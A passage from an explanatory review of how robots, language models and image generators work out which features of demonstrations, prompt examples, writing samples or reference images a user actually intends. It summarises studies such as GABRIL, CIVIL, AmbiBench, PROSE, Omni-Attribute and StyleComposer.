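- **Noisy choices.** Tien and colleagues simulated people who sometimes chose at random, cared more about the end of an attempt, skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The learned rewards still predicted choices well, while the robots' behaviour became much worse.
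- **Missing information.** In a version of the feeding task where learning had worked, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the network couldn't observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food.

An assistant writing web pages could make the same mistake as the feeding robot. It might learn from the clinic owner's choices between drafts that she prefers friendlier sentences, which is one of the features she intended. But if all the drafts were rather stiff, it would have no evidence of how friendly a sentence can be before it becomes silly.

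### Showing the machine what matters

Recent remedies ask the demonstrator for more than the action, or try to work out the reason behind it.

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. Training penalizes the network when its areas of strongest activity differ from the places where the person looked. Once trained, the network works without eye tracking. The method beat plain cloning by an average of 27.1% when the previous action was displayed on the screen, and by 13.0% when it was not. In driving, the gain was about 8%. The 179% figure in the paper's abstract compares the method's gain with the gains of rival methods.

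In some games, gaze recovered only part of the lost score. In Qbert, displaying the previous action cut the score of plain cloning from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze raised it to 5,840. The method assumes that people mostly look at what matters to their decision. It also works on regions of an image, so it does not address a copycat that infers the last action from changes across the whole scene.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets people show a robot which parts of a demonstration matter. Before teaching the robot to make coffee, a person sticks small printed markers on relevant objects, such as the cup. They can also give spoken instructions during the demonstration, for example "pick up the cup". Software finds the named objects and hides the rest of the picture while the robot learns. A second stage teaches the robot to extract the same features from ordinary images,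 without markers or instructions.

Dai and colleagues use linear regression to explain the need for this. Suppose a bowl stands beside the cup, and the two always move together in the demonstrations. Let *c* be how far the cup has moved from its usual place and *b* how far the bowl has moved. The robot's hand should move by *c*, but because *c* = *b* in every demonstration, the rules "move by *c*", "move by *b*" and "move by 3*c* − 2*b*" all fit perfectly. If the cup later moves 30 centimetres and the bowl 40, the rules move the hand 30, 40 and 10 centimetres respectively.

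If *W* is the correct list of weights and *X* is the table of observations, then *W* + *V* fits the observations equally well for any *V* with *XV* = 0. More demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup don't rule out any such *V*, but one with the bowl elsewhere could.

They also argue that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but their equations don't support this. The variance they derive for each weight depends on the number of demonstrations but not on the number of features, so doubling the features requires roughly twice as many demonstrations to keep the total squared error constant.

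In simulations and on a real arm, robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained by the alternatives, especially in new situations. People needed less than 15 seconds to attach the markers for the coffee task, and Dai and colleagues report that total teaching time fell because the robots needed fewer demonstrations.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a method that needs nothing from the demonstrator beyond the demonstration. A model that handles images and text proposes several possible goals, written as short programs. A planning system then works out how someone with each goal would sensibly have acted, and the goals that make the demonstration most likely score highest. The model uses these scores to propose better candidates. In a new room, the robot makes a new plan for the highest-scoring goal instead of repeating the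 demonstrated movements.

This is the Bayesian calculation from the poster gallery, except that a planner supplies the likelihood. A detour is evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct route was available, much as the woman's use of her forehead was informative only when her hands were free. The size principle also applies, so precision counts as evidence too. Suppose somebody puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. If only one in twenty easy ways of moving the mug would have kept it upright, the odds of the goal "on the coaster, kept upright" over "on the coaster" rise by a factor of 20.

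After one demonstration, the success rate was 34 percentage points higher than with a similar system that planned without this scoring. After three, it was 28 points higher. The robot could only pick up, move and place things. The method also can't recover a goal that the model never proposes.

### Where the comparison with a user's request breaks

The clinic owner's single reference is an extreme case of the cup and the bowl, because all of its features occur together. Features can also occur together across several examples in a language model's prompt. A remark from the owner about the booking button would serve the same purpose as a marker on the cup.

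But every experiment in this section had a standard that settled which feature was right. A brake light doesn't make it necessary to stop, even if a driver believes it does. No fact about clinics or web pages settles whether the owner's page should be green. A causal graph of how patients book appointments might include the button but not the colour, and she could still want the colour. Similarly, Dai and colleagues mention that a common method of training robots alters the colours in images so that the robot learns to ignore them, which backfires if the user cares about an object's colour.

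Such tastes can't be inferred from effort either. Keeping a mug upright takes care, which suggests a purpose, but linking to a green page takes no more work than linking to a blue one.

The assistant could instead try to find out what caused the owner to choose the bakery's page, but the answer might mislead it. Perhaps she chose it because she buys bread there every morning and had the page open, although she wants no bread on her own page. She does want the booking button, but she might have sent the bakery's page even if it had lacked one.

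Trial runs need a reward, which here only the owner can supply by reacting to drafts. Both of de Haan's methods therefore become ways of consulting her, as with the robots that ask which feature matters. The idea that carries over best is to show her drafts that differ where the plausible interpretations of her request differ, such as one in green and one in blue.

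## Tests of language models on ambiguous examples and writing samples

A language model can pick up the wrong feature from the examples in its prompt, without any further training. Researchers have mostly studied this with sorting tasks. They choose examples that fit two rules, then give the model new items that the two rules would sort differently, so each answer shows which rule the model followed.

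### Two early tests

In 2022 Tamkin and colleagues built AmbiBench, a set of six such tasks. In each one, a model labels short sentences X or Y according to one feature. The features come in three pairs, and every sentence varies in both features of its pair:

- whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the place is indoors or outdoors
- whether a leader is religious or secular, and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she"
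- whether the sentence has a proper noun, and whether it has a negation

The sentence about the duck in the canyon, whose label could refer to the animal or the place, belongs to the first pair. Suppose the prompt labels that sentence X and "The director is in the museum" Y. "The hiker is in the meadow" is then X if the label depends on whether the place is outdoors, and Y if it depends on whether the subject is an animal.

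The two examples don't show which feature is intended, so Tamkin and colleagues varied the instruction before them. One version named the feature, and the other replaced the name with "category withheld". Each model answered 720 prompts per version, and 84 people answered one prompt each.

When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close, and the other models did poorly. When the instruction didn't name the feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On negation, however, people were right every time, apparently because a "not" stands out so much that they assume it matters. The models did not show the same tendency. An assistant faces a similar problem when a user thinks it is obvious which part of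 an example drew their attention.

A second experiment used more examples instead of clearer instructions. Each model worked through 720 sequences of 20 sentences, with the correct label following each answer, and 96 people did one sequence each. Tamkin and colleagues used an ideal Bayesian learner as the upper bound on performance. It guesses until the examples single out one feature, then makes no mistakes. Each sentence after the first has a 50% chance of separating the two features, so five examples are enough to identify the correct one about 94% of the time.

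The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the people, but both scored well below the ceiling. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the model superhuman, since people may tire over 20 questions. The ceiling is also a harsh standard because the ideal learner considers only the two features that matter, while people and models also had to rule out sentence length, alphabetical order and other possible features.

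Models can learn to handle this kind of ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues trained an older model, davinci, on 272 ambiguous sequences from four of the tasks. On the other two, it then caught up with text-davinci-002. Training it on similar sequences in which only one feature varied did not improve its performance.

One small experiment in the paper is closer to an ordinary request. An employee shows a model the commands for creating online storage for two colleagues. Both colleagues have Japanese names, and both commands put the storage in Amazon's Japanese region. The employee then asks for storage for Margaret Richards. The Japanese region could be company policy, in which case it is an intended feature, or it could have been chosen because of the colleagues' names.

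The model, text-davinci-002, sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another. It switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding an example of a person from the same group with storage in Japan almost eliminated the problem. But the employee would have to notice the problem first, and a wrong region is easy to miss in a long command.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which of two rules language models prefer when nothing in the prompt favours either. They gave each model 16 labelled examples, such as eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The labels could depend on the reviewer's opinion or on the subject of the review. The model then labelled 1,200 items for which the two rules gave different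 labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. With only two labels, every answer followed exactly one of the rules, so a model with no preference would follow each 50% of the time.

In each pair, one rule matched the usual purpose of the data, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The other relied on a less obvious feature, such as the subject, length or final punctuation mark. On average, text-davinci-002 followed the less obvious rule on 30.5% of the test items and the usual rule on the rest. Si and colleagues then tried four ways of steering models towards the less obvious rule.

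| What they changed in the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels with a meaning, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction naming the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half of the examples now fit only the intended rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The percentages measure how often each model followed the less obvious rule. For text-davinci-002, the instruction raised this rate by 24.2 percentage points, the explanations by 33.8 and the new examples by 21.1. The explanations were short fixed sentences, such as one saying that a review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1.

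In the last row, all 16 examples fitted the intended rule, and eight of them contradicted the usual one. An ideal learner choosing between the two rules would need only one of those eight, yet text-davinci-002 still followed the usual rule almost half the time. Si and colleagues suggest that models may partly recognise a familiar task in the examples instead of working out a new one from the labels.

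The averages combine features with very different results. In one task, the model read pairs of sentences, and the usual rule was whether the second followed from the first. When the intended rule was whether the text came from a government document or from fiction, meaningful labels raised text-davinci-002's figure from 28.7% to 95.5%. When the intended rule was which sentence was longer, meaningful labels lowered the figure from 27.3% to 22.8%, and an instruction raised it only to 34.1%.

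### Newer tests

These models are years out of date, and a search found no reruns of either test on current models. The figures therefore don't show how today's assistants would divide their answers between two rules. Studies from 2026 cover parts of the question.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, published in October, tested whether models apply definitions or copy the nearest example. Their prompts teach a small invented language. One prompt gives the endings for "small" (-il), "big" (-or), "one" (-um) and "many" (-nak), then shows three of the four combinations:

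| Meaning | Word | With endings |
|---|---|---|
| small, one | gib | gib-il-um |
| small, many | vok | vok-il-nak |
| big, one | zud | zud-or-um |
| big, many | wug | ? |

Yang and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to "wug-or-nak", which follows from the definitions, with the probability it gave to "wug-or-um", which copies the ending of the closest example (the other big thing).

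Of 17 openly available models, six gave the copied answer much more probability than the correct one, eight did the reverse, and three fell in between. Size alone didn't explain the split. Pythia-12B, a research model with 12 billion parameters, gave the copied answer 80% of the two answers' combined probability, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave it 9%. Qwen3-8B almost always gave the correct answer more probability, and wrote the correct form on 93% of prompts when it had no options to choose from.

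The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and five of the six models that copied belonged to the Pythia family. Today's leading models are unlikely to fail this test. They are more likely to fail on requests that don't define a correct answer, which this test always does. Failing it is like returning the bakery's page to a clinic owner who wrote out exactly which features she wanted.

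The training experiments may be more useful to people who build assistants. Yang and colleagues penalised a small model for attending to the ending it tended to copy. The attention almost disappeared, but the model still never wrote the correct form, so discouraging a model from copying doesn't teach it what to write instead. They also gave a larger model a further round of training, replacing 3% of the text with invented documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them. The model went from almost never writing the correct form to almost always writing it, but models trained this way showed no clear gains on other tests of combining rules.

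*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (November 2026) tests models that read both images and text. The images contain conflicting cues, such as one object at the top and another at the bottom, and the example answers show which cue to follow. The examples barely changed the models' behaviour. When asked to state the rule, Google's Gemma-4-12B usually named the top/bottom distinction correctly, but it answered with the bottom object whichever one the examples indicated.

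AmbiBench showed the opposite gap. After 20 examples, the two OpenAI models labelled sentences well but did poorly at naming the feature they were using, though they sometimes succeeded when it involved religious leaders or proper nouns. Naming a rule and following it are evidently separate abilities, so if an assistant tells the clinic owner that it will keep the layout and change the photographs, she should still check the page.

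The images also included a cue hidden in their frequency pattern. The models never described the object this cue pointed to, and often concluded that the example answers were wrong. An assistant could similarly "correct" a feature of a reference because it can't see why the user likes it.

More examples help most when they distinguish between the possible rules, as with the cup and the bowl. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested this with pairs such as a company and a person associated with it. If founders still ran all the companies in the examples, for instance, the rule could be "founder" or "chief executive". The researchers drew two, four or eight examples from either a set that fitted several rules or one that pointed clearly to a single rule. Models did better with the second set, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

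Mistakes in the examples also affect models differently than they would affect an ideal learner. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models had to infer an arithmetic operation, such as addition, from a list of examples, one of which was wrong. How much the wrong example hurt performance depended on its position in the list, which would not affect the Bayesian calculation for the posters. The researchers suspect that models represent both the correct rule and the conflicting one but sometimes fail to settle on the correct one.

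### From sorting to writing

Sorting tests give clear results because when two rules would sort an item differently, the model's answer can match only one of them, and nobody has to judge the answer's quality. These tests have shown that models favor some rules over others when examples are ambiguous, and that a short explanation can help more than several extra examples. The second finding comes from a single old model, but it is easy to apply.

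A sorting test makes a model choose between features, but a web page can have both the bakery's single column and its green. A model that prefers one feature in a sorting test might still copy both when it designs a page, so these tests make over-copying hard to observe.

Tests with one-letter answers also can't show whether a model copies the wording of its examples. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) describes research on "copy bias", in which models copy the wording of examples instead of learning the task. A writing assistant with this bias might sort reviews perfectly and still copy a sentence from an example review into a new one.

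Models may be better at writing than some of these results suggest. A model that fails to classify sentences by length may still write a short page when a user asks for one. Si and colleagues suggest testing open-ended generation in future research.

### Inferring preferences from writing samples

Some researchers have tested models directly on writing samples. A user gives the model texts they have written and wants new ones in the same style. Most of the old subject matter is incidental, but the samples don't show which features belong to the style and which to the subject. A writer who keeps mentioning networks may like the word or may simply work on networks.

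Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, describe a method called PROSE, which turns samples into a written list of preferences. When the user supplies a new sample, the method works as follows:

1. The model does the same writing task itself, using its current description of the user's preferences.
2. It compares its text with the user's and changes the description to reduce the differences.
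3. It writes the text again with the new description and repeats the comparison, up to five times.
4. It splits the description into separate preferences, such as "use emojis", and rates from −2 to 2 how strongly each of the relevant earlier samples supports each one. It deletes those with a low average.

The last step is meant to remove incidental features. If only one e-mail contains a joke about a dog, "joke about dogs" should get a low rating and be dropped.

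GPT-4o played the users, each with a hidden list of preferences for summaries or e-mails, and provided five samples per user. A language model, prompted separately, then rated how well the assistant's writing showed each preference on the hidden list, again from −2 to 2. The table gives averages over four models. The last column is scaled so that writing produced without any preferences scores 0% and writing produced with the true list scores 100%.

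| What the assistant worked from | Average rating | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −1.00 | 0% |
| Preferences inferred by CIPHER, an earlier method | 0.14 | 40% |
| Preferences inferred by PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| The user's samples | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE's preferences and the samples | 1.49 | 88% |
| The true list | 1.83 | 100% |

The 33% improvement that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report over CIPHER is the difference between 40% and 73% on this scale. Putting the samples in the prompt worked better on average than using PROSE's list, though PROSE scored slightly higher with GPT-4o as the assistant (1.35 against 1.32). In a small comparison with 16 human judges, combining the list with the samples beat using the samples alone 69.4% of the time.

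Samples worked best when the preference was for a whole format, such as writing in the style of a tweet. The models often listed separate features, such as emojis and one or two hashtags, without identifying the format they belonged to. The inferred list worked better for tone, such as when a user wanted sharply critical paper reviews. A clinic owner might therefore benefit from supplying both the bakery's page and a sentence about its tone.

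Checking preferences against several samples added less than two percentage points. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that the check had deleted two main kinds of preference. Some, such as "be concise and direct", described what models do anyway. Others, such as "include personal details about characters", fitted only one passage, and the model did not apply them when the next text had no characters.

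The small gain may reflect the scoring more than the check. The rating counts how many of the user's true preferences appear in the text, so it detects under-copying. An unwanted feature doesn't lower the rating unless it interferes with a wanted one. If the clinic owner's true preferences were "friendly" and "short", and the assistant inferred "friendly", "short" and "mention bread", a short, friendly page that mentioned bread could get full marks. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have difficulty detecting irrelevant preferences.

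They also found the opposite flaw in an earlier benchmark for this task. It included preferences such as "clear", which a model's writing may satisfy without any samples, so a good score on them doesn't show that the model inferred anything. They replaced these preferences with ones that models wouldn't satisfy by default. This makes the test more informative but less like ordinary requests, since many users do want clear writing.

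### Explicit style profiles

*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, November 2026) used research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts by real people, taken from LongLaMP, an existing benchmark for personalised writing. The model received up to four of a user's earlier texts and details of a new one, such as its title and key terms. The researchers then compared the model's output with what the user had written.

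The benchmark's usual prompt gives the old texts and a brief instruction such as "Following the given patterns". Patel and colleagues first had the model fill in a profile covering 28 aspects of style, from hedging and sentence length to how the author ends a text. For each aspect, the model recorded a pattern, quoted evidence for it and, in most cases, noted what to avoid. It then wrote a draft from the samples and revised it twice using the profile. In effect, the profile is a written guess at *F* that a user can read and correct.

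Across three models, three kinds of text and three measures of word overlap, the new method beat the usual prompt in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2% on average. A judge model also rated its style as closer to the user's in eight of nine settings, though the average gain was only 0.21 points on a five-point scale.

Most of this gain doesn't require a profile. Patel and colleagues also tried using a single prompt to have the model work out the author's style silently, write a draft and check it against the samples. On judged style, the full method beat the single prompt in five settings, tied in one and lost in three. When the model wrote from the profile without seeing the samples, it did worse than both on word overlap in all 27 comparisons. The samples evidently contain information missing from the 28 written descriptions, although some of it may be subject matter, which also raises word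 overlap.

More revision also has limited value. In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a second model criticised drafts of reviews for tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance. A judge model's score for the Yelp reviews rose from 0.496 to 0.543. Across the datasets, the gains levelled off after three to five rounds. The critic also saw other customers' reviews of the same business, so part of the improvement may have come from the content of those reviews.

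To test what limited their method, Patel and colleagues showed the revising model the text the user had written. Word overlap then rose sharply for two of the three models, while the same kind of revision without that text changed little. Some of the rise was copying, since 57% of the abstracts that one model revised this way contained a run of eight words that appeared in the user's text but not in the task or the samples. Even so, missing evidence seems to have limited the method more than too little revision did.

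### What the profiles got wrong

The profiles show how a model separates a person's style from features that happen to appear in a few samples. One reviewer of soul records ended reviews with a sign-off containing a website's name and the year 2008. The model recorded both this sign-off and the reviewer's fractional star rating as marks of the reviewer's style. The review that the researchers had held back ended with the sign-off but had no fractional rating, and nothing in the profile distinguished the two habits.

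Patel and colleagues measure how well a model predicts what somebody wrote, which is not always what that person would want from an assistant. If the reviewer asked an assistant for a new review today, the copied sign-off would be eighteen years out of date, even though it was a successful prediction. An accurate prediction would also reproduce misspellings that a user can't spot but wouldn't want.

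The model based another profile on four abstracts about computer networks. It described their author as using no personal pronouns and recommended avoiding extensive use of the first person. The abstracts were mostly impersonal, but two included the phrase "We previously showed", which the model had quoted as its evidence. The author's next abstract contained "we propose" and "we derive". The model had turned the first person's rarity in four texts into advice against using it.

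Those two abstracts were also nearly identical. The model's output listed this similarity as further evidence of a stable style, but a near-copy of a text adds very little information about its author's habits. The same problem would arise if the clinic owner sent two pages built from one template.

In the same profile, the model made a more basic mistake by listing the prompt's separator lines, such as "SAMPLE 1" between dashes, as part of the author's formatting. The prompt's formatting may also have affected the reviews. All three models scored at least one point higher out of five on formatting when they wrote from the profile alone than when they drafted from samples. The prompt had presented those samples with labels such as "Rating" and "Product", which the models may have copied into their drafts. Patel and colleagues list removing such artefacts from their prompts as a next step.

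## Measurements of image generators given reference images

Scores for writing assistants often miss unwanted features copied from a reference, such as bread on a clinic's page. These are easier to spot in pictures. If a user asks for the colours of a cat painting and the new picture contains the cat, the generator has visibly copied too much. Researchers call it *leakage* when incidental features of a reference enter the output although the user asked for a different feature.

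To use a reference picture well, an assistant has to work out which feature the user means and copy it without the rest. Researchers have told nearly all the image systems they tested which feature to copy, so the scores measure only the copying.

### How a reference steers a picture

An image generator typically starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The user's text prompt steers every step. To use a reference image as well, the system passes it through an *encoder*, a network that turns the image into numbers that steer the generator along with the prompt.

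Common encoders such as CLIP summarise the whole picture, whatever the user wants from it. The summary mixes subject, pose, lighting and colour, so the generator can't easily copy one without the others. Chen, Siarohin and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Attribute*, blame this mixing for leakage. When they tried to copy only a person's identity, ordinary encoders also carried over the lighting and clothes.

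Lee, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *StyleComposer*, traced the mixing inside Flux, an openly available generator. Flux treats a picture as a grid of patches, which exchange information through *attention*. Each patch has a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. If *Q*, *K* and *V* hold these lists for every patch and *d* is the length of a query, attention computes

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

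Each patch compares its query with every key and takes in a mixture of the values, weighted toward the patches whose keys match best. Including the reference's keys and values lets the new picture draw on the reference. In one test, the prompt was for a fruit basket and the reference was a painting. The output took on the painting's palette and brushwork, but also its figure under an umbrella.

Lee and colleagues then interfered with one part of this mechanism at a time.

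| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the reference's keys, so that they no longer belong to their values | Almost no texture comes across, but most of the colour does |
| Give the reference's values the same average and spread as the new picture's | No colour comes across, but about half of the texture does |
| Use the reference's queries in place of the new picture's | The layout comes across, with some colour and texture, and the match with the prompt halves |

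Flux also allows more direct control of colour. It works on a compressed picture with 16 numbers at each position, and three directions in that 16-dimensional space hold nearly all the colour. Editing the hue, saturation and brightness of five scenes put 93% of the change in those three directions, compared with the 19% expected if the change were spread evenly over all 16 dimensions. So every way of bringing in a reference carries several features at once, but each feature has one place where it is easiest to control.

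### Training an encoder to isolate a feature

Chen and colleagues built an encoder that takes a picture and the name of a feature, such as "hairstyle", and is meant to return numbers that describe only that feature.

Its training uses pairs of related pictures, mostly two shots from one photo session. A model that handles images and text lists which features the two share and which differ. For example, both might show the same woman in the same blazer, smiling in one and looking worried in the other. An in-house collection supplied 23.7 million such pairs.

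The encoder receives one of two pictures and the names of all the features they share, and the generator has to recreate the other picture from the encoder's numbers and a text description. The *generative loss* measures how much the result differs from the real second picture, which pushes the encoder to keep detail. The list of shared features has to be complete. Leaving any out made the encoder go back to recording the entire picture, presumably because the generator still needed the missing feature to recreate the second picture.

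A *contrastive loss* pushes the encoder to leave things out. Let + be a shared feature, such as the blazer, and − a feature that differs, such as the facial expression. Write ψ(+, −) for the similarity between the first picture's numbers for the blazer and the second picture's numbers for the expression, and likewise for the other combinations. The loss is

−log [ ψ(+, +) / (ψ(+, +) + ψ(+, −) + ψ(−, +) + ψ(−, −)) ].

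The loss is small when the two sets of blazer numbers resemble each other and the other combinations don't. An encoder that ignored the feature's name would return the same numbers for the blazer as for the expression, so all four similarities would be equal and the loss would be log 4, or about 1.39. The encoder can get a lower loss only by using the name.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the contrastive loss and the temperature, a setting inside ψ, and GPT-4o scored the resulting pictures. In the table, "separation" is how much more alike the encoder's numbers are for shared features than for differing ones.

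| Contrastive loss | Separation | Match with the named feature | Match with the prompt | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.002 | 0.651 | 0.873 | 0.797 |
| Low temperature | 0.121 | 0.639 | 0.875 | 0.803 |
| Final setting | 0.608 | 0.641 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| High temperature | 0.738 | 0.513 | 0.914 | 0.855 |

The match with the prompt measures leakage indirectly, because the prompts describe a new scene and a picture that also contains the reference's background will fit them badly. Moving from no contrastive loss to the final setting lowered the named-feature score by 0.01 and raised the prompt score by 0.023. Moving from there to the high temperature lowered the named-feature score by a further 0.128 and raised the prompt score by only 0.018. Up to a point, better separation reduces over-copying without much under-copying, but beyond that point further reductions in over-copying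 come with more under-copying.

Ten people also rated the finished encoder against other systems. These are their scores for ten abstract features, such as pose, lighting and artistic style.

| System | Receives the feature's name | Match with the named feature | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-VL, used as an encoder | Yes | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| FLUX-Kontext, an image editor | Yes | 0.47 | 0.93 |
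| Qwen-Image-Edit, an image editor | Yes | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Omni-Attribute | Yes | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Qwen-Image-Edit reproduced the named feature best but followed the prompt worst, as expected of a system that copies nearly everything. Qwen-VL received the feature's name but did no better than CLIP, which didn't receive it, so a name helps an encoder little unless it has been trained to use the name. Omni-Attribute's lead almost disappeared for concrete features such as clothing and backgrounds, where its average over the three ratings, including naturalness, was 0.865, against 0.862 for FLUX-Kontext.

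Pictures from one photo session often share many features, just as the cup and the bowl always moved together in the robot demonstrations. Chen and colleagues therefore added seven smaller sets of pairs, each built around a particular feature such as a hairstyle or a camera angle. Some features still weren't separated. When the researchers asked for Vincent van Gogh's identity in new settings, the pictures mostly kept his hairstyle too. Chen and colleagues suggest adding more hairstyle data but leave open whether hairstyle is part of identity. No amount of data can settle that for a particular user, who may want van Gogh in a modern office with a modern haircut or may want him instantly recognisable.

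### Separate references for colour, texture and structure

Lee and colleagues used their findings about Flux to build a system that takes a prompt and up to three references, and requires no further training. One reference supplies the colour, another the texture (brushwork, grain and medium) and another the structure (the arrangement and scale of regions in the picture). The system changes colour only along the three colour directions, late in the process. It brings in texture through keys and values, after weakening the part of each key that records exact position, because that part helps the generator copy objects. It brings in structure through the queries, in the early steps only.

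The researchers tested the system in three ways, the first of which was whether an output matches the prompt and all the requested references at once. Their *Composition* score is the harmonic mean of the output's similarity to the prompt and to each requested reference, so a single low similarity lowers the score sharply. For example, similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.3.

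StyleComposer scored 0.621, and its closest rival, SADis, scored 0.432. The generators Flux and SDXL, which were given written descriptions of the features instead of references, scored 0.347 and 0.407. Four of the five rival systems given references scored lower than both. Most of these four accept only one style image, which put them at a disadvantage, but the comparison shows that a reference can lead to worse results than a description if the system takes too much from it. Thirty people choosing among the eight systems' outputs picked StyleComposer's 33.3% of the time and SADis's 20.0%.

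Another comparison helps show what a user can achieve by naming a feature. Three generators that accept several images received a written instruction to use the first image only for its palette and the second only for texture and artistic style. The scores below cover 100 cases and use a different scale from the previous scores.

| System | How it learns each image's role | Composition |
|---|---|---|
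| StyleComposer | Separate route for each | 0.741 |
| SADis | Separate inputs | 0.671 |
| Dual-FDM | Separate inputs | 0.584 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Written instruction | 0.478 |
| Flux.2 (Klein) | Written instruction | 0.291 |
| OmniGen2 | Written instruction | 0.248 |

Two of the generators, given a watercolour of a cat as the colour reference, painted the cat into a lighthouse scene. The instruction was clear, so they failed to copy selectively, not to understand the user. The test used only five colour references, five texture references and four prompts, and it left out the leading commercial generators, but it shows that a system can leak features outside *F* even when *F* is stated unambiguously.

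In the next test the researchers replaced one reference and kept everything else fixed, which amounts to an automated swap test. Let *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ be the outputs made with references *A* and *B*, and let *d*(*y*, *r*) be the distance between an output and a reference on the feature in question. The response is

*R* = ½ [ (*d*(*y*ₐ, *B*) − *d*(*y*ᵦ, *B*)) + (*d*(*y*ᵦ, *A*) − *d*(*y*ₐ, *A*)) ].

*R* is zero if the swap has no effect on the output, and positive if the output moves towards the new reference and away from the old one. The table compares each response with how much the same feature drifted when another reference changed.

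| Feature | Response to its own reference | Drift when the other references changed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 17.47 | 2.56 (texture), 0.67 (structure) |
| Texture | 0.194 | 0.171 (colour), 0.143 (structure) |
| Structure | 0.038 | 0.013 (colour), 0.052 (texture) |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the colour result, which is excellent, but the texture and structure results are weaker. A new colour reference changed the texture nearly as much as a new texture reference moved it in the intended direction. A new texture reference changed the structure more than a new structure reference moved it in the intended direction. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the system, because drift counts change in any direction while response counts only movement towards the new reference, but only colour shows clear independence.

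The last test increased the strength of one reference at a time. This brought the output closer to that reference by 62% for colour, 26% for texture and 48% for structure, while the distances on the other two features changed by at most 16%. A user who can adjust strengths can ask for a hint of the bakery's green instead of only choosing whether to copy it.

Another way to keep the reference's subject, such as a cat, out of the generated picture is to remove it before the generator receives anything. *Advancing Aesthetic Image Generation via Composition Transfer* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reference to two rough maps. One marks the regions that stand out from their surroundings, and the other divides a heavily blurred copy into patches of similar colour. The maps can convey a picture's arrangement with little information about what it depicts. This works because blurring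 preserves arrangement, though it would remove brushwork.

### Attaching a feature to the right subject

When given several reference images, a system can copy the right feature but put it in the wrong place. For example, if a user supplies pictures of two people, a shirt and a pair of glasses, the system might put the glasses on the wrong person. This is different from leaking unwanted content, because the user did want the glasses in the picture.

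In *StructGen*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute many such errors to the way users have to write their instructions. A phrase like "the green and white patterned shirt from image 2" describes something already visible in the image, and instructions contain more of these phrases as the number of references grows. Their system gives each reference a short identifier, such as "human 1" or "object 2", and these identifiers are used in the instruction to specify who wears or holds what.

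An existing generator was trained on 15,965 examples made from real photographs. An image editor extracted each person and object from a photograph as a separate reference, and the generator learned to reconstruct the photograph from these references. The editor shifted each person's pose slightly so that the generator couldn't learn to paste the reference in unchanged.

On the researchers' own benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored how well each picture followed the instruction, emphasizing whether each item went to the right person. StructGen beat the next-best system by 0.88 points out of ten when clothes came as separate references and by 0.76 when people kept their own clothes. On an older benchmark, its average lead was smaller, 8.08 to Echo-4o's 7.90. Echo-4o scored higher, 7.86 to 7.22, on cases that combined people, objects and a scene, where identifiers ought to help most.

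To separate the effect of the identifiers from that of the new data, Peng and colleagues also trained a version on the same photographs with ordinary instructions. It scored 0.51 for preserving faces with one person and 0.30 with several, compared with 0.65 and 0.38 for the full system, so the identifiers evidently helped to preserve faces. The researchers don't report the same comparison for clothes and objects, where the problem of attachment arises.

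Identifiers specify which picture an instruction refers to, but they can't help if the user hasn't said what to borrow from it.

### Human judgments of one aspect at a time

Models produced most of the scores in these studies, so it matters whether a model judges a single aspect of a picture the way people do. To test this, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million human judgments in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*.

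Each case consists of three generated pictures of the same subject that differ in several ways at once. For example, one of three golden retrievers might be lying down while the others sit, another might be under an overcast sky, and the third might have autumn trees behind it. Participants saw a list of aspects, such as "dog pose" and "lighting", and dragged each onto the picture that differed most in that respect, or onto "can't tell". Five people judged each case, and the researchers dropped an aspect from the test if three or more of them chose "can't tell".

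Medin and colleagues found that when people judge overall similarity, they attend to different aspects from one trial to the next. This design avoids that problem. It also means that the participants, like the generators, knew which aspect counted.

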